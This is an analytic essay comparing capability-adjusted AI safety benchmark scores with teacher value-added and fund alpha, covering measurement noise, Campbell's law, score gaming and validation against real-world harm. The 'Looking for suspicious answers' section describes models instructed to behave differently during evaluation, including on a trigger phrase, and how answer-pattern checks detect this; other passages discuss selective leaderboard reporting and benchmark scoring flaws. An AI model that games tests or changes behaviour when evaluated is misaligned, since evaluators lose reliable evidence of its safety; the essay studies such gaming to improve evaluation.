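Repeated runs would reduce the randomness in a model's answers, and more questions would reduce the chance variation that comes from which questions the test includes. Both are quicker than waiting three years for a teacher's next three classes. For most of the tests in Wang and colleagues' audit, though, the variation from question selection was already small.

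Different tests of the same concept would help more, but only if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of c with one another, the error variance of an average over n tests is

error variance of one test × [1 + (n − 1)c] ÷ n

In the shrinkage example, four tests with independent errors raised the reliability from 0.36 to 0.69. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same model graded all four, the reliability would rise only to 0.47, and B's +7 would shrink to +3.3. Adding more such tests could not raise the reliability above 0.53.

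Averaging tests that measure different things is even worse. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so refusal tests and over-refusal tests rank models in nearly opposite orders. Averaging the two would cancel most of the real differences between models. The average might be a sensible measure of how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, but it would not measure either behavior more precisely.

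The fitted line is also uncertain because it is based on only five models. At E's capability of 80, the line's predicted safety score has a standard error of 3.9 points, about as large as the noise in one test. Forty independent models with the same spread of capability would reduce it to 1.4. Testing the original five a thousand times each would remove the test noise, but the line would still be uncertain because of real differences between the models.

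A publisher could partly address this by reporting ranges instead of ranks. Suppose the line is known exactly and the five models average the same residuals over four independent tests. B's true residual then has a 95% range of +1.6 to +8.1. The ranges for A, C, D and E all include zero and overlap heavily. The publisher could therefore defend calling B safer than its capability predicts, but not ranking the other four.

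## What happens when adjusted scores carry rewards

The errors described so far can arise without anyone intending them. Once a score decides who gets a bonus or a contract, people also have a reason to change it. The psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem in the 1970s, and it is now known as Campbell's law: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track.

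Campbell admitted the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Chicago had elaborate safeguards for its vote count and very few for the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote count. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Police departments under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes sometimes failed to record complaints.

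One of Campbell's cases involved an adjusted score. Private contractors in Texarkana taught struggling pupils and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to the final test, and subtracting each pupil's earlier score did nothing to prevent this. Campbell thought that tests are useful when teachers aim at general competence but lose their value once the score becomes the goal. He also wanted researchers to evaluate programmes and refuse to evaluate individual people, who can sabotage a measurement that threatens their careers. Value-added scores and alpha are both used to evaluate individuals, which Campbell advised against.

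People can raise an adjusted score by inflating the result or by lowering the prediction. They can also take risks that rarely show up in the record, or make many attempts and publish only the best.

| Way of gaming | Schools | Funds | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating the result | Teachers changed pupils' answers | Managers smoothed the returns they reported | Inferred: one scoring rule would reward a model that always gives the same answer |
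| Lowering or choosing the baseline | Schools held back scores that would raise their next target | Funds chose flattering indices | Inferred |
| Hiding rare losses | No close equivalent | Funds sold insurance against crashes | Inferred: average scores can miss rare failures |
| Reporting selectively | Schools moved more pupils into special education, where scores often didn't count | Companies tried out new funds in private and opened the successful ones | Observed on a public leaderboard, though not with an adjusted safety score |

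### Inflating the result

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for two signs that teachers or administrators had cheated on their pupils' behalf. They used every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standardized test from 1993 to 2000.

The first sign was a large gain that didn't last. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest) and computed

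fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 95th percentile this year whose pupils fall to the 10th percentile next year scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71, while a class in the middle both years scores 0.5. A talented teacher's pupils may also gain a lot, but they should keep more of that gain.

The second sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same block of answers on many pupils' sheets, or a class might get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Without cheating, the two signs are almost unrelated. If 5% of classes were extreme on each, about 0.25% would be extreme on both by chance, so a larger overlap would suggest cheating.

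Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year. The district let them retest some classes under conditions that prevented cheating. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the other classes kept their gains.

The timing of the cheating is the best evidence for Campbell's law. In 1996, new leaders in Chicago made the tests matter much more, especially for low-achieving pupils. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the others. It was also rarer where it was harder to do, such as in mixed-grade classes that took two different tests at once.

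The best-known American case came later, in Atlanta. In 2011 state investigators reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators. A jury convicted 11 of them in 2015.

Neither city's scandal was about value-added scores, but controlling for earlier scores would also have harmed the next year's teachers. Suppose cheating raises a class's scores by 0.5 standard deviations, none of which reflects learning. With a typical coefficient of 0.7 on the previous score, the model's prediction for those pupils the next year will be 0.35 standard deviations too high. That is more than twice the standard deviation Chetty and colleagues found for elementary teachers' effects in mathematics. An honest teacher who inherits the class will get a very low value-added score and, like the teachers in the Houston case, may be unable to check why.

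For AI, the clearest example of a result that is easy to inflate is R-Judge's official score, F1. As noted earlier, a model that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. The formula shows why:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, equals π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its score is therefore 2π ÷ (1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the score is 0.690.

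The five models with lower scores do distinguish somewhat between safe and unsafe records. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 97% of the safe records correctly, the highest rate in the panel, but scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would fix this, because a model that always gives the same answer gets only 0.5. Wang and colleagues found a flaw in a scoring rule but don't accuse any developer of exploiting it.

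A less extreme version is a model that refuses too much. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Among 134 models, scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests had correlations of about −0.7 with scores on a test of answering harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise a model's average score on refusal tests by making it refuse more of everything. The correlations are not evidence of developers' motives.

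### Lowering or choosing the baseline

Campbell had heard rumours of schools that gave the first of two tests in a way that kept scores low, so that pupils would appear to gain more by the second. A school can get a similar effect by making less effort in a year whose scores will become the next baseline.

Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, found evidence that North Carolina schools held back when high scores would have made their own later targets harder. Schools there earned rewards for beating targets based on their pupils' earlier scores. Macartney compared schools with different grade spans, because a school that runs to grade 8 has to beat the targets created by its grade 5 scores, while a school that ends at grade 5 does not.

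The incentive to hold back can be fairly modest. Suppose extra teaching raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations this year and half of the gain survives until next year. If the coefficient on prior scores is 0.7, next year's actual scores are 0.05 higher and the predicted scores are 0.07 higher, so next year's residual falls by 0.02. A school that keeps the pupils therefore gains 0.08 in total from the extra teaching, a fifth less than the 0.10 gained by a school that sends them elsewhere.

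Fund managers have an easier method, because they can choose the index they compare themselves with. Sensoy (2009) found in *Performance Evaluation and Self-Designated Benchmark Indexes in the Mutual Fund Industry* that almost a third of actively managed US stock funds named an index that didn't match the kind of stocks they held. Investors still put more money into funds that had beaten the wrong index.

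A fund can gain a lot from a mismatched index. In the period Carhart studied, a fund with a slope of 0.5 on the size factor would have beaten an index of large companies by roughly 1.75 percentage points a year, on average, without any skill. A fund can also change its index later. *Moving the Goalposts?*, by Mullally and Rossi, found that American funds tended to add indices with low past returns and drop indices with high ones, which improved the funds' apparent past performance. Funds with high fees or poor results were more likely to do this, and they attracted more money afterwards but continued to underperform.

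Not every mismatch is deliberate. If Roll is right that nobody can observe the true market portfolio, a manager will always have several defensible indices to choose from.

A low result on the capability test would likewise raise a model's safety residual. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since no developer is known to publish such residuals and so none has had this reason to want a low result. A developer could also raise the residual, less conspicuously, through the choice of capability test. In the earlier example of five imaginary models, Model B was seven points above the line when the analyst used a knowledge test and almost nine points below it with a test of agent skill, so its developer would probably argue for the knowledge test.

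### Hiding rare losses

A put option is a kind of insurance. The buyer pays a small premium, and the seller must pay out if the price of a share or an index falls below an agreed level. A manager who sells puts that pay out only in a crash collects premiums every month until a crash comes.

Suppose a fund earns 0.3% a month more than government bills but has a 1% chance each month of losing 40%. Its expected return relative to bills is

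0.99 × 0.3% − 0.01 × 40% = −0.10% a month

so investors would be better off holding the bills. But the chance of three years without a loss is 0.99³⁶, or 70%. In that case the record shows a gain of about 3.7% a year over bills that never varies and has no connection with the market. All of it counts as alpha. When the loss does come, the fund will need about 14 years of its usual gains to recover.

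Statistical caution offers little protection here. Shrinkage would leave the fund's alpha unchanged, because a record with no losses appears to have no noise. The fund would be worth holding only if the monthly chance of the loss were below about 0.74%. To be 95% confident of that from the record alone, an investor would need 401 months without a loss, or more than 33 years.

A real fund seems to have worked much like this. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. The Sharpe ratio is a fund's average return above Treasury bills divided by the standard deviation of that return. The fund's manager reportedly promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if certain shares fell by more than 30%. His strategy appears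 to have included selling puts. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

Goetzmann and colleagues imagined a fund that followed analysts who always know which companies will do best within each industry. The fund would never have had a losing year from 1981 to 1999, but its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26 because its gains varied from year to year. The imaginary fund with the hidden 40% loss has an infinite Sharpe ratio until the loss occurs.

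Selling call options, the opposite kind, can also create alpha. A call pays its buyer when the index rises above an agreed level. A manager who holds the index and sells calls on it earns the premium but gives up the largest gains. The fund's return plotted against the market's forms a bent line, and a straight line fitted through it can have a positive intercept. Glosten and Jagannathan (1994), in *A contingent claim approach to performance evaluation*, note that an investor who relied on Jensen's alpha would wrongly rate such a manager as superior.

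This trick doesn't always work well. In *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011) showed that the best strategy for creating alpha without any ability to predict returns is a version of holding the index and selling calls. When options are priced according to the standard model, the alpha is so uncertain that it is negative almost half the time. It becomes much more reliable when options cost more than the index's actual volatility justifies. In practice, selling calls on the S&P 500 has produced significant alphas.

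Safety tests could miss rare failures in a similar way. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one of every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A test with 500 such requests has a 61% chance of recording no failures, but if users send a million of them a day, the model will fail about 1,000 times daily. Adjusting the score for capability doesn't help, because the residual contains no information about failures the test didn't find. An average score also counts one disaster in 500 requests the same as one trivial slip in 500.

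This comparison is only an analogy. An average can miss failures even if nobody hid them. Evaluators can also search for failures, as they do in jailbreak tests, whereas an investor can't rerun the last three years with a crash in them. A test made up entirely of ordinary requests is closer to the spotless fund record.

### A measure that resists manipulation

In a related paper, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, start from the point that anyone judged by a measure has an incentive to game it. Their alternative to alpha and the Sharpe ratio, as Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, presents it, is

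Θ = ln{average of [(1 + r) ÷ (1 + r_f)]^(1−ρ)} ÷ [(1 − ρ) × Δt]

Here r is the fund's return in one period, r_f is the return on bills and Δt is the length of the period in years. The constant ρ measures how strongly an investor dislikes risk, and researchers usually set it between 2 and 4. The result is roughly the guaranteed annual return above bills that that investor would find as good as the fund's actual record.

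Rácz lists four conditions for a measure of this kind. First, it must give each fund a single score. Second, the score must depend on percentage returns, not fund size. Third, managers must not be able to expect a higher score from departing from the benchmark unless they have special information, in which case they must be able to. Fourth, the measure must be consistent with how financial markets set prices. Alpha fails the third condition because managers without special information can raise it by selling calls.

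The formula penalises large losses heavily. With ρ = 3, each month contributes 1 ÷ (growth relative to bills)² to the average, and a lower average means a better score. In the example above, an ordinary month contributes 1 ÷ 1.003² = 0.994, while the month with the 40% loss contributes 1 ÷ 0.6² = 2.78.

| Record of the imaginary fund | Score (Θ) with ρ = 3 |
|---|---|
| 36 months without a loss | +3.6% a year |
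| 36 months with one loss of 40% | −25.6% a year |
| A very long record, with a loss in 1% of months | −7.1% a year |

The last row is the correct assessment of the fund. But 70% of such funds would still score +3.6% after three years, because no formula can penalise a loss that hasn't happened. The measure is manipulation-proof in the sense that an unskilled manager can't gain on average by gaming it, but one short record can still badly mislead an investor.

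Rácz also describes a warning sign, the doubt ratio, which compares a fund's scores at two levels of risk aversion:

doubt ratio = Θ(2) ÷ [Θ(2) − Θ(3)] + 2

A fund with ordinary ups and downs scores noticeably worse when ρ is higher. If its scores were 3% and 2%, its doubt ratio would be 5. For a fund whose returns never vary, the two scores are identical and the ratio is infinite, so the imaginary fund would attract suspicion even before its loss. In a sample of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had doubt ratios above 150, and other statistical checks also flagged about 80% of those. An honest fund with very steady returns would also have a high ratio, so a high ratio is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof.

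### Why pay is harder to fix than measurement

Hedge fund managers commonly charge 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows that a manager with no skill can imitate a skilled manager's returns without knowing how the skilled manager earns them.

Suppose the skilled manager beats bills by 10% every year and the imitator has $100 million in bills. The imitator sells options that pay out $110 million in total if an unlikely market event happens. If the event has about a one in eleven chance of happening, a fair price for the options is $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay the buyers. It beats bills by 10% if the event doesn't happen and has nothing left if it does. The imitator can repeat this every year, and the chance of lasting ten years is 1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%.

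Foster and Young calculate that if bills pay 5%, the imitator would expect to earn somewhat more than $40 million in fees over the decade, while the skilled manager would earn over $80 million. The imitator's investors gain nothing on average, even before fees.

The usual remedies don't solve this. Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund is above its previous peak, but the imitator's fund rises every year until it collapses. Delaying the bonus for ten years still leaves the imitator with an expected final payment of about $43 million, because the growth of the fund offsets the risk of losing everything. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't deter the imitator either.

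Penalties look more promising. Suppose each manager must deposit an amount D, which investors keep if the fund collapses. Let G be the factor by which the skilled manager beats bills over the whole period, and let F be the total fee. The skilled manager could invest D privately and gain D × (G − 1), so the contract is attractive only if

F > D × (G − 1)

The imitator receives the fee with probability 1/G and loses the deposit otherwise, so the contract is attractive to the imitator if

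F ÷ G > D × (1 − 1/G)

Multiplying both sides of the second condition by G gives the first, so any deposit large enough to keep out imitators who care only about expected earnings also keeps out skilled managers. With a deposit of $10 million and G = 1.1¹⁰, both kinds of manager need a fee of at least $15.9 million.

Foster and Young (2010) conclude in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their past returns. Investors would also need to see the managers' positions and strategies. They contrast this result with performance measures, some of which resist manipulation. A measure can give a collapsed fund an enormous negative score, but investors can't make the fund's manager pay them a correspondingly large sum.

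The result doesn't transfer directly to AI, because it depends on options markets and on returns that nobody can rerun. But it suggests caution about rewarding a developer for a good test record alone. Evaluators who can also see how the developer trained and tested the model are in a better position, like investors who can see a fund's holdings.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A fund company can start several small funds with its own money, wait a few years and open only the most successful to the public. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in this private stage beat other new funds by 3.5 percentage points a year after adjustment for risk. When they opened to the public, they attracted more money than other new funds, but they no longer earned higher risk-adjusted returns.

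Luck can easily produce a gap of that size. If unskilled funds have a typical error of 5 percentage points a year, the best of five will show an alpha of about 3.4 points a year over three years. An analyst who looks only at the surviving fund cannot see the other four. Evans found that leaving out young funds removed the distortion.

AI developers have done something similar on Chatbot Arena, the voting leaderboard later renamed LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had tested many versions of their models privately and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study and defended private testing, saying it was open to every developer.

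Using the same votes to choose the best of 27 versions and to advertise it inflates the advertised score. If the versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen version would remove this bias. Choosing the best version is still sensible product development, and some of the resulting advantage is real.

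This is probably the clearest observed case of gaming in AI discussed here, but the score measures users' preferences, which not all researchers count as safety. The nearest example from a test that is clearly about safety comes from Ren and colleagues, who describe Google DeepMind citing the comprehension questions in a test of social stereotypes, though that might have been an honest choice of metric. A developer could also run a safety test on many versions of a model and publish the best result, but this is an inference.

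### Looking for suspicious answers

Statistical checks can catch some of this after the fact. The Chicago method works best on crude cheating. When Jacob and Levitt tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves, it missed many moderate cases. The first of its two signs also requires the next year's scores, so a district may have paid the bonus before it has this evidence.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI. A model that fails easy questions but passes much harder ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. They tested a check for such patterns by telling models to behave differently during an evaluation, and set its threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

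| What the models changed | Detected from the answer pattern |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in one category of questions | 90% |
| Behaviour only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| Behaviour on every question | 35% |

Combining this check with a comparison against the model's earlier results raised detection to between 94% and 97% in all three cases. The comparison needs a trustworthy earlier record, which a new model won't have.

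A flag is also weaker evidence than these rates suggest. If five models in 100 changed their behaviour in one category of questions, the answer-pattern check would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag nine or ten others, so only about a third of the flagged models would have actually changed their behaviour. An evaluator could follow up with a retest, as Chicago did. All the models in the experiment were following instructions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch.

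## Whether adjusted scores predict outcomes outside the test

An adjusted score with known flaws could still be worth using if it predicted something that matters more than the test. Parents want good teachers mainly because they care how their children's lives turn out. If value-added scores predicted adult earnings, that would be good evidence that they measure teaching, even with some sorting bias and noise. Similarly, alpha can be checked against what investors gain, and AI safety scores against the harm that models do in use.

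### Value-added and adult earnings

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) linked the school records of about one million children to US tax data. They used the same value-added forecasts as in their study of bias and adjusted the adult outcomes for each class's earlier scores and other traits.

Pupils who had a teacher one standard deviation better for a single grade were 0.82 percentage points more likely to attend college at age 20, compared with an average of 37%, and earned about 1.3% more at age 28. If the 1.3% gain held for a whole career, each pupil would earn about $39,000 more in total, or $7,000 discounted to age 12.

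Chetty and colleagues estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would add about $250,000 to the present value of each class's lifetime earnings. That assumes the district knows teachers' true value added when it decides whom to replace. If it has to estimate value added from three years of test scores, the gain is about $185,000, so noise in the estimates reduces the benefit by roughly a quarter.

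The adult outcomes also helped identify suspicious scores. Teachers in the top 1% of value added often showed the same jump and collapse in scores that had suggested cheating in Chicago. These teachers had very little effect on their pupils' later lives. Chetty and colleagues left them out of the main estimates, which would otherwise have been 10% to 30% smaller.

### Test gains that fade

Most of a good teacher's effect on test scores soon disappears. After three or four years, only about 25% of the original gain remains.

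This makes the earnings result somewhat puzzling. A teacher one standard deviation better raises scores by about 0.13 standard deviations, and among otherwise similar pupils, those who score one standard deviation higher earn 12% more. The original gain predicts 0.13 × 12%, or about 1.6% higher earnings, while the quarter of it that remains predicts only 0.4%. The estimated effect of 1.3% is much closer to 1.6%.

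One possible explanation is that good teachers also build habits or skills that later tests don't measure but employers reward. Another is that the earnings estimate includes some advantage the pupils already had.

Equal test gains in different subjects also don't predict equal outcomes later. Chetty and colleagues rated colleges by their former students' earnings. For the same rise in test scores, elementary English teachers raised the average rating of the colleges their pupils went on to attend 2.3 times as much as mathematics teachers did. A district that ranked all its teachers by test gains would miss this difference.

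### The dispute over controls

Family background strongly predicts adult earnings but only weakly predicts one year's growth in test scores. The sorting of pupils among teachers could therefore distort the link between value-added scores and earnings even if the scores themselves are nearly unbiased. Rothstein found that North Carolina schools whose teachers had higher value-added scores also had pupils whose characteristics made them more likely to plan on college.

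The North Carolina data do not include earnings, so Rothstein used high-school records. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of having a teacher who is one standard deviation better. The first two results columns compare classes, and the last two use staff turnover.

| Outcome | Classes, original method | Classes, more controls | Turnover, no controls | Turnover, controlling for earlier scores |
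|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduating from high school | +0.34 | +0.22 | +0.38 | +0.26 |
| Planning to attend college | +0.60 | +0.36 | +0.61 | +0.41 |
| Planning to attend a four-year college | +1.35 | +0.73 | +0.45 | +0.09 |

Every estimate shrinks when controls are added, and none in the last column is statistically significant. Rothstein concludes that no claim about teachers' long-run effects has a strong basis.

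In their reply, Chetty and colleagues argue that the extra controls remove part of the real effect, because a regression that compares teachers can attribute some of that effect to the pupils' backgrounds. They also reject the control for earlier scores in the turnover study, as they did in the dispute over sorting bias.

They add that the North Carolina sample is too small to rule much out. The estimate of +0.41 for planning to attend college has a 95% interval of roughly −0.06 to +0.88, which includes both zero and the +0.86 they found for actual college attendance in New York.

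The evidence for an effect on college attendance seems reasonably good, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence on earnings is weaker because it comes only from comparing classes. When Chetty and colleagues used teacher turnover to estimate the effect on annual earnings, the interval ran from −$581 to +$665, too wide to confirm or contradict their main estimate of about $350.

### What test-based scores miss

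Value-added scores may miss most of what good teachers do, even if they predict later outcomes. In *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, Jackson (2019) calculated two value-added scores for the teachers of about 574,000 ninth-graders in North Carolina, one based on test results and the other on an index of behaviour that combined absences, suspensions, grades and whether pupils moved up to tenth grade on time.

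A teacher one standard deviation better on the test-based score raised students' chance of graduating on time by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 1.46 points for the behaviour score. The two scores were only weakly related. Among the third of teachers with the worst behaviour scores, nearly 40% were above average at raising test results.

According to the working-paper version of Jackson (2018), *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, using measures of both test scores and student behavior more than doubles the predictable variation in teachers' long-run effects, compared with using test scores alone.

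The behaviour index has an advantage in this comparison, because moving up a grade on time is a step towards graduating on time. Teachers could also easily game it by inflating grades or not reporting misconduct. Jackson suggests rewarding teachers for their pupils' behaviour in the following year, when another teacher records it.

### Alpha that investors cannot earn

Alpha may not measure how much most of a fund's investors gain, which is the outcome that matters. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2026), in *Rethinking Mutual Fund Performance*, point out that alpha assumes investors can freely short the benchmark, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. Ordinary savers, who hold 88% of the assets in US mutual funds, rarely do this.

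Suppose a fund with a beta of 1 loses 2% while its benchmark loses 3%. Its alpha is +1%. An investor who buys the fund and shorts the benchmark makes 1%, because the short position gains 3%, but an investor who can only buy the fund loses 2%. Alpha is still useful to someone who would otherwise have held the benchmark, since switching to the fund would have saved them a percentage point.

DeMiguel and colleagues propose "achievable alpha" for investors who don't sell short. They first find the best mix of benchmark factors that such an investor could hold, then regress a fund's return on only the factors in that mix. The table gives the share of funds with a positive alpha before fees.

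| Benchmark | Traditional alpha | Achievable alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Market only (CAPM) | 53% | 52% |
| Carhart's four factors | 52% | 29% |
| Vanguard funds | 61% | 35% |

Part of the fall in the Carhart row may occur because the achievable version replaces each factor with a portfolio that an investor can hold without shorting. The Vanguard row is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same funds in both columns. With every benchmark except the CAPM, more than 70% of funds also moved to a different tenth of the ranking.

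The gap between the two alphas widened during the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic. Traditional alpha is therefore least informative for ordinary savers when they are likely to care most about losses.

DeMiguel and colleagues conclude that alpha depends on both the fund and what the investor can do. A manager may really have added one percentage point that only some investors can turn into a gain.

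### Safety scores against outside measures

AI safety scores have no equivalent of the tax records. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared safety benchmarks with three outside measures: whether models succeeded at 40 simulated retail-service tasks, avoided blackmail and leaks in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and resisted 50 forbidden requests under three jailbreak templates.

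The first row below gives the unadjusted correlation of each outside measure with the capability composite. The other rows give each safety benchmark's correlation with those measures after adjustment for the composite. Each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability composite | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
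| R-Judge (harmless records labelled correctly) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only one of the nine adjusted correlations, AgentHarm with resisting jailbreaks, is clearly different from zero, and its interval is wide (+0.17 to +0.97).

The two tests overlap. Wang and colleagues gave seven language models neutral descriptions of the tests, without results, and all seven put both in the category of blocking harm. A tendency to refuse everything is a less likely explanation, because AgentHarm scores were almost uncorrelated with refusing harmless requests.

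The result also depends on two models that lack usable AgentHarm scores. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would fall to +0.46 and its interval would include zero.

The other eight correlations are too imprecise to show that safety scores don't predict behaviour. With a panel this small, a true correlation of 0.4 would have only about a 35% chance of reaching statistical significance, and a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 to have an 80% chance. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 would require about 47 independent models.

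Chetty and colleagues used about 650,000 records for their main earnings estimate. A relationship as weak as the one between a single teacher and a pupil's adult pay would be undetectable in a study of 20 AI models.

### Failed attempts that count as safe

AgentHarm gives a model credit for being bad at causing harm. Its grader checks how much of each harmful task the model completed, and Wang and colleagues convert this to

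safety = 1 − average share of the harmful tasks completed

Suppose one model refuses eight of ten harmful tasks and completes the other two. Another attempts all ten but completes only a fifth of each. Both get a safety score of 0.8, although the second refused nothing. If the second model's developer improves its tool use, its score could fall to zero without any change in what it is willing to do.

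Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the panel, had the highest AgentHarm safety score (0.89) of the 18 models in the main comparison. The score alone doesn't separate the model's refusals from its failed attempts.

Adjusting for capability should help, but the composite covers only knowledge. A model with a lot of knowledge but poor tool use would still get a good residual. Poor tool use would produce a negative correlation between AgentHarm and task success, and the adjusted correlation is negative (−0.23), though far from significant.

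A score that gives models credit for incompetence might predict low harm today but stop doing so once models improve. AgentHarm's grader records refusals separately, so a publisher could report the refusal rate beside the completion score.

### Contribution and level

An adjusted score measures how much better a result is than the baseline predicts. The unadjusted result also matters to most people. Investors pay their bills out of total returns, and a pupil who made excellent progress this year may still be unable to read a job application.

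For AI, the level that matters to the public is total risk. A simple version is

expected harm = harmful requests × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose a developer replaces an old model with a more capable one that attracts more users and can do more damage when it fails.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests per day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Failure rate predicted from capability | 2% | 3% |
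| Actual failure rate | 2% | 2.5% |
| Adjusted score (points better than predicted) | 0 | +0.5 |
| Average harm per failure | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Expected harm per day | 20 units | 375 units |

The new model has the better adjusted score, and its developer may deserve credit for that, but expected harm has risen almost nineteenfold. On tests of hazardous knowledge, where scores worsen as capability rises, a model can also score better than its capability predicts and still have more hazardous knowledge than its predecessor.

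The raw safety score doesn't measure total risk either. If the new model's failure rate were 1%, half the old model's, expected harm would still be 150 units a day because people use the new model more and each of its failures does more damage.

An investor who can short the market can keep a fund's alpha and remove most of its market risk. Nobody can do the equivalent with an AI model, because its users and the public get the capability along with the safety work. A capability-adjusted score could help a funder decide which safety team to support, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs an estimate of total risk.

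Researchers should validate an adjusted score by comparing the harm done by models with similar capability and use, much as Chetty and colleagues adjusted earnings for pupils' earlier scores and other traits. But they should compare a measure of total risk with total harm.

### What could serve as the long-run outcome

Wang and colleagues note that none of their outside measures estimates harm in actual use. Incident records and field audits could provide evidence of such harm.

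An incident record would list real harms and the model version involved in each. Researchers would also need developers to supply usage figures, because incident counts alone would be misleading. A model with 12 incidents in 2 million sessions has twice the incident rate of a model with 30 incidents in 10 million sessions.

Researchers would also need a common rule for what counts as an incident and how severe it is. Otherwise, a developer that searches its logs carefully would look worse than one that waits for complaints. Even with good reporting, the incident data would have sorting bias if companies gave the strongest models the riskiest jobs. Researchers would need to record the kind of task to correct for it.

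A field audit would avoid some of these problems by drawing a random sample of real sessions and having reviewers check them without knowing which model produced them. The main difficulty is that serious failures are rare. To distinguish reliably between a model that fails once in 1,000 sessions and one that fails once in 2,000, an auditor would need to review about 47,000 sessions from each.

Human reviewers could hardly read that many, so auditors would be tempted to use language models. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with human experts' ratings and the teachers' value added. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models that agreed more with the experts did not do better at identifying the classes that learned more, and many did worse. Combining the ratings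 of models that agreed unanimously increased the mismatch with learning. Auditors would therefore need to check automated graders against confirmed harms, not just against other graders.

The most convincing audit would also use random assignment. A company that offers two models of similar capability could route comparable requests to them at random, which would remove differences in who uses which model. Before the audit, researchers would publish the adjusted scores and the difference in failure rates they predict. If the scores predicted a difference of one percentage point and the audit found half a point, they would have ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference by a factor of two. One pair of models couldn't validate the score in general, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison across many pairs and several developers.
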